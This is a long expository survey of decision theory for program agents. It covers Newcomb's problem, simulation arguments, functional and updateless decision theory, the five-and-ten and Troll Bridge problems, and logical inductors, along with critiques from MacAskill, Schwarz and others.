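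In evidential decision theory, the better choice depends on s. Let f be your credence that the closed box is full if the programs aren't equivalent. The box is full with probability s + (1 − s)f given that you one-box, and (1 − s)f given that you two-box. The difference is s, so one-boxing has the higher expected value when s × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, or s > 0.001. This agrees with Lewis's threshold of 0.5005, because the average of your two conditional credences in a match is (1 + s)/2, which equals 0.5005 when s = 0.001.

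One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", because most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that each one-boxer could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and that their own closed boxes were already empty when they chose.

### You may be the simulation

The predictor has to run B to find out what it chooses. That run may include everything in your own deliberation, even the belief that you are looking at two boxes. If so, you can't tell whether you are facing the real boxes or are the program the predictor is running to decide how to fill them.

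The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* uses this uncertainty to argue that a causal decision theorist should one-box. The predictor copies you, runs the copy on a fake version of the choice, fills the closed box accordingly, and then offers the original the real choice. If you are the copy, your choice comes before the prediction and causes it. In the comments, Neal compares being unsure which one you are to knowing that you are descended from a famous person but not whether you are the grandchild or the great-grandchild, a kind of ignorance that causal decision theory can handle.

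Let p be your credence that you are the simulation, and suppose that you care only about how much money the real agent gets.

1. If you are the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the closed box. The real agent takes that box whatever else it does, so your one-boxing gains it $1,000,000.
2. If you are the real agent, one-boxing loses you the $1,000 in the open box.
3. One-boxing is therefore better when 1,000,000p > 1,000(1 − p), which means when p exceeds 1/1001.

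The other run's choice adds the same amount to both options, so you can compare them without knowing what it chooses. The post sets p at 1/2 and gives each choice by the other run equal probability. With those numbers, one-boxing is worth $750,250 and two-boxing is worth $250,750.

Two runs could be you if the programs are equivalent, and only one if they are not. Counting each possible run equally makes your credence p = s/(1 + s), which exceeds 1/1001 when s exceeds 0.001, the same threshold as under evidential decision theory. You could instead keep your credence in equivalence at s and divide it evenly between the two runs, which gives p = s/2 and a threshold of about 0.002. Philosophers disagree about which way of counting is right, but the choice makes little difference here.

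The step from s to p also assumes that you could be the equivalent program, which isn't always true. The predictor could do just as well with a long table of A's outputs for every input it might use as with a copy of A, but looking up an entry involves no deliberation. Neal relies on a functionalist view of consciousness, on which an accurate simulation of a person's thoughts is itself conscious. He adds that if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several of them, you may do best to choose at random.

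The simulation must also be unable to tell that it is a simulation. Otherwise, the program could one-box when it saw a sign saying "simulation" and two-box in the real run, where there is no sign. The prediction would then be wrong, and the program would collect $1,001,000.

### Why uncertainty about who you are may not be enough

The assumption about what you care about is harder to defend. Suppose that the simulated agent and the real agent each care only about themselves, and that the predictor switches the simulation off as soon as the simulated agent has chosen. The simulated agent then gains nothing from either choice, while the real agent gains $1,000 by two-boxing. The expected advantage of two-boxing is $1,000(1 − p), which is positive unless you are certain that you are the simulated agent.

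The argument shows only that causal decision theorists who care about their copies in a particular way will one-box. One can reply that the simulation ought to care about the real agent, or that a sensible designer would make it care, but this changes the agent's utilities, and causal decision theory is supposed to work for any utilities.

The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy raises the same problem. You may not know which copy you are, but each copy wants points only for itself and neither causes the other's move, so a causal decision theorist still defects. Giving one copy a blue hat and the other a red one removes the uncertainty. If the hats don't affect the choice, the copies still make the same move. Anyone who thinks the copies should cooperate therefore needs a reason other than each copy's uncertainty about which one it is.

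Another objection is that the self-location argument seems to miss what persuades many one-boxers. If you practised with toy money, you would find the closed box full whenever you one-boxed and empty whenever you two-boxed, however elaborately you tried to trick the predictor. After a few hundred rounds you would probably feel that you could decide what was in the box, and you might never have wondered whether you were a simulation. This doesn't prove that one-boxing is right.

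### Choosing the output of the shared computation

*Timeless decision theory*, which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed, changes the causal graph. It adds a logical node, a variable that stands for the output of a computation rather than for a physical event. Call this node L, for "what program A returns on input x". If B is equivalent to A, the graph has these arrows:

- from L to your move;
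- from L to the result of the predictor's run, and from there to the contents of the closed box;
- from your move and from the contents of the closed box to the money you receive.

There are also earlier, ordinary physical causes. For example, the graph in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* starts with your mind at 7 a.m., before the prediction.

A causal decision theorist intervenes on your move. This changes how much you take from the open box but leaves the closed box as it was. A timeless decision theorist intervenes on L, and both your move and the contents of the closed box change with it. If B isn't equivalent to A, the arrow from L to the predictor's run is missing, and the box is full with probability f whatever L is. The expected values are then

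one-boxing: 1,000,000 × (s + (1 − s)f)

two-boxing: 1,000,000 × (1 − s)f + 1,000.

One-boxing is better when s exceeds 0.001. Unlike the self-location argument, this calculation doesn't require the simulation to be conscious or to care about anyone. The real agent can know that it is the real agent and care only about its own money.

Timeless decision theory gives the same sum as evidential decision theory here, but the two theories make different recommendations when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The gene doesn't depend on the output of your decision algorithm, so the graph has no arrow from L to the gene, and timeless decision theory recommends smoking. Arbital gives the same answer for a similar case.

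Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, present a more general version. Let Q be the agent's decision algorithm. The agent chooses the output π that maximises

Σ (utility of result o) × (probability of o if Q returned π),

where the sum runs over all possible results. In Arbital's version of the formula, π is a policy, which assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The "if" is neither evidential nor causal, but expresses the logical dependence that Soares and Levinstein call subjunctive dependence.

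### Decisions and policies that come before the prediction

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, takes another approach and looks for a physical cause that existed before the prediction. He had been a two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that complaining about rewards for irrationality sounds "self-pitying".

In the usual graph, the agent's move and the prediction each have an arrow to the money, but no arrow connects them. Spohn adds a node for the decision, meaning the whole state of beliefs, desires and intentions that leads to the move. If the agent was in this state early enough, it caused both the prediction and the move. An agent who evaluates possible decisions by their effects will then decide to one-box, and every arrow in the graph is an ordinary causal one. Spohn calls this a reflexive decision graph because it includes the agent's own decision situation.

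Spohn's clearest example is the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan will check your intention, and you get the money whether or not you then drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't sincerely intend to. Spohn answers that you should decide to drink before midnight, firmly enough to rule out reconsidering. That decision causes both the result of the scan and the drinking.

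Nobody asks you to decide early in Newcomb's problem. Spohn suggests that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and that deliberation only reveals this commitment. He admits that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion.

That objection has less force against a deterministic program. The code of A, together with x, fixes the output before the run begins, and running the program only reveals it. But the code existed yesterday, before the deliberation, so it would be more natural to treat the code as the common cause.

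Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a policy-based causal decision theory. The agent evaluates policies because predictors and simulations respond to how an agent would act in a given situation. He thinks causal decision theory is right about which kind of dependence matters but wrong to ignore predictors. His agent also disregards some of its observations.

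Suppose the predictor wrote B by studying A's code. If your policy had been different, A's code would have been different, and so would B and the contents of the closed box. If s is your credence that B derives from your code in this way, the calculation is the same as before, and one-boxing is better when s exceeds 0.001. But if the predictor picked B from a collection of alien programs, and B happens to be equivalent to A, then A's code had no effect on B. Your policy then has no causal path to the box, even if you are certain that the two programs return the same output.

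A conventional causal decision theorist will still object that you can't change yesterday's code. Before the predictor has read the code, the objection doesn't apply, and a programmer who follows causal decision theory should write a program that one-boxes. But once the predictor has filled the boxes, the programmer's reason for writing that code doesn't by itself give the running program a reason to one-box.

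Ellery Eells's argument about agents who know what causes their choice, which Spohn discusses, also favours two-boxing. But an agent that is a program may know its entire code, the common cause of its choice and the prediction, without knowing what it will return. Only a logically omniscient agent would be certain of the prediction from knowing that cause.

### A predictor that doesn't run your program

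Suppose A uses the slow loop from the opening example to add up the numbers from 1 to a thirty-digit n, and one-boxes if the total is even. The predictor has read the code and uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead, so it can work out A's choice in a moment. This short calculation doesn't include anything like A's run, so A can't be a simulation run by the predictor.

A program this simple doesn't deliberate, but the example shows that accurate prediction doesn't always require simulation. Neal's claim is about human beings, whose choices he thinks could be predicted near-perfectly only by simulating their thoughts.

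Neal also describes less accurate predictors that use only statistics. In one example, the participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. It may be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing here, as it does whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Neal recommends two-boxing, because taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever common causes link your choice to the prediction.

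His impersonal version of the problem makes the case for two-boxing clearer. The predictor fills everyone's closed box if most people in the population would one-box, and leaves everyone's empty otherwise. You know that either 80% or 20% would one-box, and you consider the two equally probable. If you see yourself as typical, then the probability that the box is full, given that you one-box, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

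So your choice is still good evidence about the box. But all the closed boxes have the same contents, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

The next table compares the recommendations. It assumes high credence that the predictor works as described, and that a simulation cares about the real agent's money.

| How the predictor works | Self-location | Earlier code or policy | Logical node |
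|---|---|---|---|
| runs a faithful copy of A | one box | one box | one box |
| reads A's code and finds a shortcut | both boxes | one box | one box |
| runs an unrelated program that happens to be equivalent | both boxes, unless you could be that program | both boxes | disputed |
| uses statistics about similar agents | both boxes | both boxes, if the policy didn't affect the data | both boxes, on the usual reading |

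The philosopher William MacAskill considers the last entry a serious problem for functional decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. This predictor isn't running your algorithm, so the theory seems to recommend two-boxing. He argues that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running your algorithm either, and that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

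Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, was partly sympathetic but doubted that one should always one-box against such weak predictors. He also thought the prediction may depend somewhat on your choice even here. Suppose that 10% of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale they read as children, and that you are one of them. If you had chosen differently, perhaps the rest of that 10% would have too, which could slightly change what the predictor expects of Scots.

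MacAskill also argues that functional decision theory's recommendations depend too much on tiny differences. If one turned a simple physical process, step by step, into a sophisticated predictor, the theory's recommendation would suddenly switch from two-boxing to one-boxing at some step. Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has such switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse the recommendation.

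### Which program is a machine running?

When we assign the credence s, we assume that there is a fact about which program the predictor's machine ran. MacAskill denies that there is such a fact until someone interprets the machine's inputs and outputs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly where the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and negates it. But if a minus sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation.

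This example is only a minor problem if dependence matters rather than sameness, because the foreign display depends completely on the sum under either interpretation. In Newcomb's problem, the way the predictor fills the box also shows how it interprets B's output. If it puts in the million when the machine prints 0, then 0 stands for one-boxing.

His other example is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs a program if one can map its states onto the program's states, and a complicated process allows many such mappings. Part of the US economy might happen to match your decision algorithm under one of them. If your algorithm had returned something else, would the economy have been different too? An agent that answered yes would have to consider irrelevant economic effects when deciding whether to take one box or both.

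Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must avoid this consequence, but nobody in the exchange offers such an account. He argues that we need one anyway to answer other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering. The self-location argument also requires one, because you can't be uncertain whether you are the simulation unless there is a fact about which processes are running you.

### Who draws the arrows?

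According to Arbital, there is no general algorithm for building causal graphs that include logical facts. It isn't clear that timeless decision theory's graphs can represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. For example, it's unclear whether the two programs for π, which use different formulas, should share one node or have two nodes connected by a theorem. If they have two nodes, whether an intervention on one changes the other depends on where we put the arrow.

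Barnett uses graphs that satisfy a condition called sufficiency, which requires any two correlated variables to have a common cause if neither causes the other. The bettor on π can read both programs, and so learn every relevant physical fact about how they will run, and still consider their outputs correlated. No physical common cause remains to explain the correlation, so the bettor's graph needs a node for the mathematical fact.

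But a correlation doesn't determine the direction of an arrow. To test whether a switch controls a lamp, one can flip the switch and watch. But nobody can make a fixed program return a different output on the same input, because changing the code gives a different program. Demski suggests that ordinary methods of learning causes might produce logical arrows anyway. A robot playing repeatedly against an exact copy of itself would find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to work out that the two run on separate computers. He adds that arrows found by accident this way may not be the ones the theory needs.

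Defenders also point out that causal decision theorists usually take their graphs as given. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes to base decision theory on structural equation models, which use an equation for each variable to describe how it depends on its direct causes. These equations make a modeller's assumptions explicit, but the modeller still has to decide whether the equation for the closed box includes your move, your code or the output of your program.

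In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to having an agent suppose that its algorithm returned an output it doesn't return, while remaining certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms refute the supposition, so the agent's credences under it are incoherent. He asks why the agent shouldn't suppose something that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes here". Demski answers that logical inductors show how an agent can do without certainty about every consequence of the axioms. But he says that so far they provide only a kind of conditional credence, which is closer to evidential decision theory.

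### Is one-boxing good advice or a good disposition?

The critics also doubt functional decision theory's advice when the agent can see what the predictor did. In MacAskill's example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death. Right is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", she would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill replies that you can see the bomb, and that someone who knows the result of each option should choose the better one.

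Demski defends the advice by evaluating it from before the prediction, when a policy of taking Left saves $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases. On this view, complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a good bet after losing it. Another commenter points out that if the simulation saw a bomb too, you may be the simulation. A selfish agent would still take Right, since only a real agent can burn, so taking Left requires caring about one's copies. The theory therefore seems to rely on this assumption, as the self-location argument does.

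Schwarz doubts that functional decision theorists do better overall. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but his father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends having them and being miserable. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this result and says winning agents would have the children. Schwarz agrees that agents known to refuse blackmail are less likely to face it, but says a causal decision theorist with a strong sense of pride would get the same benefit.

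MacAskill prefers to apply causal decision theory separately to acts and to dispositions. On this view, defecting against another agent can be the right act even if being a cooperator is the right disposition. A June 2026 blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, claims that hardly any academic decision theorists accept functional decision theory. It draws a similar distinction, arguing that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, and that which dispositions to have and how to program an AI are separate questions. One response was that this settles the dispute by definition.

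*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (July 2026) argues that the two camps have been answering different questions, and treats the newer theories as accounts of commitment. This fits a programmer who writes A before the predictor arrives and wants A to be committed to one-boxing. It is less helpful to a program that is already running, has no such commitment, and has to choose.

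## An agent that assigns probabilities to its own output

In the prisoner's dilemma and in Newcomb's problem, program A had to guess what another program would return. A's own output on x is also a mathematical fact, and an agent that can read its own code may have credences about it.

In the five-and-ten problem, a program A chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by returning 5 or 10, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. Another program, U, runs A and returns the amount that A ends up with. To choose, A estimates how much it would get if it returned 5 and how much if it returned 10. Since A returns only one of these numbers, one of the estimates is about something that never happens. The right choice is obvious, but it's hard to specify a method of reasoning that reliably makes it.

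### When an output has credence 0

The natural estimate for returning 10 is the expected payoff given that A returns 10, as in evidential decision theory. Suppose A knows U's code and gives each of its own outputs credence 0.5. Then its credence that U returns 10, given that A returns 10, is 0.5/0.5, and the estimate is $10. If A's credence that it will return 10 falls to 0.001, the ratio is 0.001/0.001 and the estimate is still $10. But if A proves that it will return 5, its credence that it will return 10 falls to 0, the ratio becomes 0/0, and the estimate is undefined.

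A coherent agent that knows its own code is in this position from the start, because its output is a theorem. Demski and Garrabrant note that giving up logical omniscience doesn't remove the difficulty, since an agent without it may still find the proof.

After A has proved what it will do, it still needs estimates, because the proof is about A's code, and that code chooses by comparing estimates. If A substitutes $0 for the undefined value 0/0, it takes the $5, as it had proved it would.

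Using implications instead of ratios doesn't help, because an implication with a false premise is true. If A returns 5, then "if A returns 10, U returns 0" and "if A returns 10, U returns a million" are both true. A needs a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if a fixed program had returned a different output. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) named logical counterfactuals and policy selection as two ideas that pointed to promising research.

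### A proof that makes itself true

Suppose A does rely on implications. It searches, up to some very large limit, for proofs in Peano arithmetic of sentences of the form

"if A returns 5, U returns x, and if A returns 10, U returns y",

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. One would expect the search to fail. But let S be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0.

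1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves S, and that the search reaches the proof. A then returns 5.
2. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because A doesn't return 10.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning about the two programs, so it proves that a proof of S would make S true.
4. By Löb's theorem, which also made the two FairBots cooperate, Peano arithmetic proves S. If the search is long enough, A takes the $5.

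S is true, and A has made no logical mistake. A takes the $5 because returning 10 "implies" getting nothing, and that implication holds only because A takes the $5. More thinking won't help, since the proof is valid. Experience won't help either, since A never takes the $10 and so never learns what it would get.

This agent returns 10 only by default, but an agent that doesn't rely on a default may also fail. Suppose A looks for any proofs about what its acts lead to, shortest first, and takes the better act. It takes the $10, because the non-circular proofs are very short. If we replace U with a program that provably agrees with it everywhere but is harder to analyse, those proofs become longer while the circular one hardly does, so A may find the circular one first.

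Demski and Garrabrant also consider adding uncertainty. If A is only 95% sure that it faces this problem, the circular argument often still works within that 95%. Or suppose A always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Its estimate for going right is then well defined, but it describes what happens to a damaged agent. If A goes left only because of that estimate, it has reasoned badly.

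### Acting against proofs and acting at random

One standard patch is the chicken rule. Before doing anything else, A looks for a proof that it won't perform some act, and if it finds one, it performs that act immediately. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, because a proof that A doesn't return 10, for example, would make A return 10, and Peano arithmetic would prove that too.

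The rule also blocks the circular proof. U's code provably returns 10 if A returns 10, so a proof that U returns 0 if A returns 10 would yield a proof that A doesn't return 10, which can't exist.

An agent that uses credences can follow a similar rule and perform any act whose credence falls to 0, or below some small number ε. In the other standard fix, random exploration, A ignores its estimates with probability ε and picks an act at random. Every act then has positive credence, so the ratios are defined, and A occasionally sees what each act leads to.

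The direct harm from exploration depends on what the acts are. If A explores in 1% of rounds and chooses by coin toss in those rounds, it takes the $5 in one round out of 200, losing 2.5 cents per round on average. But if the worse act destroys the world, A has a more than 99% chance of performing it within a thousand rounds.

Another problem is that exploration reveals only what happens when A acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant describe an explorer who applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who won't steal. A random theft may go well, because the interviewer couldn't predict it or doesn't think a one-off theft is worth punishing. An applicant who concludes from this that it should steal, and makes a habit of it, won't get the job. Yet A can't treat its random acts as a special case, because it would then learn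 nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

### Choosing the best result that has a proof

The first agent went wrong by rejecting the $10 because of a proof that taking it led to nothing. The forum post *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* describes an agent that never rejects an act because of such a proof. To choose an act, it needs only one proof that the act leads to a good result.

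The simplest version has one act and one good result. Let a be the sentence "A acts" and o the sentence "the good result occurs". Gödel's technique for self-reference lets us construct a so that

a is true exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that a implies o.

This is called a modal fixed point, because the sentence a appears in its own definition, inside the operator "Peano arithmetic proves that". The sentence o may depend on a in different ways:

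| How the good result depends on the act | Does A act? | Does the good result occur? |
|---|---|---|
| it occurs in any case | yes | yes |
| it never occurs | no | no |
| it occurs exactly if A acts | yes | yes |
| it occurs exactly if A doesn't act | no | yes |

In the last row, A would act only if Peano arithmetic proved that acting implies not acting, which is equivalent to proving that A doesn't act. If A did act, Peano arithmetic could also prove that A acts, and would be inconsistent. So A doesn't act, and the good result occurs. A gets the good result in every row where it is possible.

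When there are more acts and results, the agent collects all the provable sentences of the form "if A performs this act, that result follows", picks the one with the best result, and performs the act. The collection may include circular implications about acts that A doesn't perform, but they do no harm. A makes the premise of its chosen implication true by performing the act, so the result has to occur if Peano arithmetic proves only truths. A therefore gets the best result in the collection, which is $10 in the five-and-ten problem.

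A commenter on the post pointed out that A automatically treats any program provably equivalent to its own as a copy. If Newcomb's predictor runs such a program, A can prove that one-boxing yields the million, so it one-boxes. Nobody has to decide where to draw an arrow from a logical node. The same commenter thought the name "logical causality" was too grand, because the method covers only A's own acts and can't handle a supposition like "What if π were 3?"

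The method works when every act provably leads to some result. It doesn't use credences, so the agent can't act on a result that is merely probable. One suggestion was to have the agent prove lower bounds on expected utility, but this still makes no use of theories of logical uncertainty.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem that defeats this agent, and Demski has written about it at length. A can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If A crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if A crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. A takes the act with the best provable result, and stays off the bridge by default.

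Let E be the sentence "if A crosses, it gets −10". Peano arithmetic can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves E, and that A crosses anyway.
2. Since A takes the act with the best provable result, it must also have found a proof that crossing leads to something better than −10.
3. The two proofs together show that A doesn't cross. But A does cross, and Peano arithmetic can prove that by writing out the run. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
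4. The troll then blows up the bridge, and A gets −10.
5. So a proof of E would make E true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves E.

A finds the proof and wades through the stream. This is understandable, because A acts only on proofs and can't prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But A is also certain that the bridge would have exploded, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. A chess player who reasoned this way might reject a good move, thinking that only an irrational player would make it and that such a player would lose the rest of the game.

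The version with credences is worse. A now assigns credence 0 to any statement that Peano arithmetic refutes. It follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if its credence that it will cross is 0. Otherwise it maximises conditional expected utility and does not cross if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if A crosses because of the chicken rule.

Suppose again that Peano arithmetic proves E, and that A crosses. Crossing can't have had the higher expected utility, so the chicken rule must have made A cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again yields a proof of E, so A never crosses, no matter how unlikely it thinks the chicken rule is to apply. A isn't weighing a risk, because it would still not cross if the explosion lost A only a millionth of a point.

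Random exploration doesn't help if the troll counts it as a dumb reason to cross. Demski claims that an agent that explores and uses a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, then find the circular proof and stop crossing. He doesn't give the full argument for that case. One sceptic asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money wanted to cross.

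Conditional credences seem to cause the problem here, as they did in the example of smoking and the gene. The possible inconsistency of A's logic corresponds to the gene.

### Counterfactuals that match conditional credences without coming from them

In a later forum post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski thinks people have been looking too hard for the one correct way to imagine a program returning something else. Probability theory made progress by stating what makes credences coherent and leaving the rest to the individual, and he proposes treating counterfactuals the same way. One basic constraint is that if A performs an act, its counterfactual about that act must match what happens.

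He also argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, because one can construct a Dutch book against any agent for which they differ. But A needn't calculate its counterfactuals from its conditional credences, and this is enough for it to cross the bridge.

Suppose A's counterfactual expectation for crossing is 10 and wouldn't change if Peano arithmetic proved E. Such a proof would lower A's conditional expectation to −10, but A would still cross, because it chooses by its counterfactual expectation. It would be crossing for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof of E therefore wouldn't make E true, and the circular argument fails. Since no proof of E turns up, A's conditional expectation also stays at 10, and the two expectations would differ only if there were such a proof.

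The troll could instead punish anyone whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski replies that it would then punish everyone who doesn't decide by conditional expectations. Those who do decide that way never cross, so nobody could cross safely and there would be no dilemma.

The unsolved part is why the two expectations should match in ordinary cases. Demski considers an agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the big one. The market that sets its expectations contains traders with two hypotheses. Here q is the credence that A will one-box:

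| Hypothesis | One-boxing would pay | Two-boxing would pay |
|---|---|---|
| the boxes' contents are fixed | 10q | 10q + 1 |
| the contents depend on A's output | 10 | 1 |

Suppose that A one-boxes and gets $10. Tickets on what one-boxing would pay can now be settled at $10, but nobody ever observes what two-boxing would have paid. If most of the money belongs to traders who think the contents are fixed, tickets on two-boxing trade at $11, and the price can stay there forever. Traders who bet that two-boxing would pay $1 probably never get their money back, even though their hypothesis gives the right value for whichever act A performs.

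Refunding bets about acts that A doesn't perform would remove this disadvantage. But ordinary conditional bets respond to proofs, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem. Demski wants conditional bets that don't respond to proofs, but says he hasn't yet constructed any.

### Two obstacles for agents with logical inductors

Refunded bets also cause a problem. Garrabrant described two obstacles to basing a decision theory on logical inductors, the first of which he called "untaken actions are not observable". Suppose A plays the five-and-ten problem every day and takes whichever bill has the higher conditional expectation according to a logical inductor. With some logical inductors, A settles on the $5.

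To construct one, give a single trader most of the money at the start. It uses conditional bets to keep the expected value of returning 5 at about $5 and that of returning 10 at about $0, so A takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about returning 5 are accurate and its bets about returning 10 are refunded. It can do the same the next day, so the market never corrects the error. Exploration makes the trader lose money on its false bets, and A then takes the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds.

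But exploration fails if the reward depends on predictions. Suppose A scores as many points as the number it returns, plus 100 times the logical inductor's credence that A will return 5. This resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has exactly the same information as A.

| A's habit | Credence that it returns 5 | Points for returning 5 | Points for returning 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost always returns 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
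| almost always returns 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

The logical inductor can't predict when A will explore, so its credence is the same whichever number A returns that day. Returning 10 therefore always scores 5 points more in exploration. A learns to return 10 and ends up with about 11 points a day, when it could have had about 104. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a program that tries to imitate it.

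Garrabrant called the second obstacle "no updatelessness for computations". A knows the value of a bit, while a much more powerful predictor gives 0 and 1 credence 1/2 each. A again receives as many points as the number it returns. If the bit is 1, A also receives points equal to 100 times the predictor's credence that A returns 5 when the bit is 0.

If the bit is 0, A gains by returning 10. If the bit is 1, A can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0, so it returns 10 again. It gets about 10 points either way. An agent that returned 5 for bit 0 and 10 for bit 1 would get 5 points in the first case and 110 in the second, an average of 57.5. Before learning the bit, A would want to commit to that policy.

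### A bet on a digit of π

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his credence p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If Bob expects her always to hide her card, hiding a low card costs her 25 cents and showing it costs nothing. But if she shows only low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws one. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for always hiding.

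The post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether the same policy makes sense when a computation takes the place of the card. A predictor tells A that it has looked up the millionth digit of π. If the digit is even, it asks A for $100. If the digit is odd, it gives A $10,000, but only if A would have paid had the digit been even. Before computing the digit, A gives each case credence 1/2, so a policy of paying is worth

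0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

A then computes the digit and finds that it is even. Paying now only costs $100.

The post argues for paying with a case in which A can't compute the digit itself but must write a program that can. The program will face the offer, and A will get the money. A only has to decide whether the program pays if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet on the digit. With credence 1/2, A should write a program that pays. If A itself would refuse in the program's position, it would rather leave the choice to the program. To avoid this instability, A would have to keep its original credences about mathematics forever and use them in every such decision.

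Several people in the discussion objected that, after the computation, an odd digit looks as impossible to A as 2 + 2 = 5, and it's strange to keep paying for the sake of a case that contradicts arithmetic.

Another objection is that the offer may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what A would do after verifying that the digit is even, but a correct verification would show that it is odd. One reply was that the predictor should conclude that A would pay if "the digit is even, so A pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so A refuses". A critic asked why A should lose the money merely because the digit has a very short proof. Perhaps a computation can serve as a coin only if it is harder than predicting the agent.

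A third objection is that computing the digit differs from making an observation. In updateless decision theory, an agent learns from an observation where it is among a fixed set of possible worlds. When A computes the digit, it learns that some of those worlds were never possible. On this view, A should re-evaluate its whole policy with the corrected set, and refuse.

The agent must also choose which earlier credence to keep. Paying looks worthwhile as long as the credence in an odd digit is above 1/101. An agent that computed the digit before it first considered the offer would never have committed to paying. With a logical inductor the choice is even more arbitrary, because the criterion allows any credences on a given early day. Demski and Garrabrant add that an earlier self can choose a policy only for possibilities it can foresee, and a realistic agent keeps thinking of new ones.

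The argument for paying seems right as advice to someone writing the program. The dispute over whether it also gives the running program a reason to pay is the same as in Newcomb's problem, except that here the program knows exactly what paying will cost it.

### Testing promises instead of imagining other outputs

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), an agent faces a sequence of decisions. In round t it chooses one of finitely many options, states an estimate eₜ of that option's reward, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory needs no estimates for the options the agent doesn't choose, and doesn't assign them rewards.

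The agent compares itself with a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, the average of eₜ − rₜ is at most 0.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. Over these tests, the sum of (reward − promise) must fall without limit along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

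In other words, the agent may keep ignoring a better offer only if that hypothesis keeps breaking its promises.

In the five-and-ten problem with rewards of 0.5 and 1, one hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises 1. An agent that always takes the $5 can't estimate more than 0.5 in the long run without overestimating, so the hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, and the agent has to test it. In every test the reward is exactly 1, as promised, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. To meet both conditions, the agent must estimate 1 in all but finitely many rounds and receive 1 on average. The rich trader's false bets were never tested in this way, because they were always refunded.

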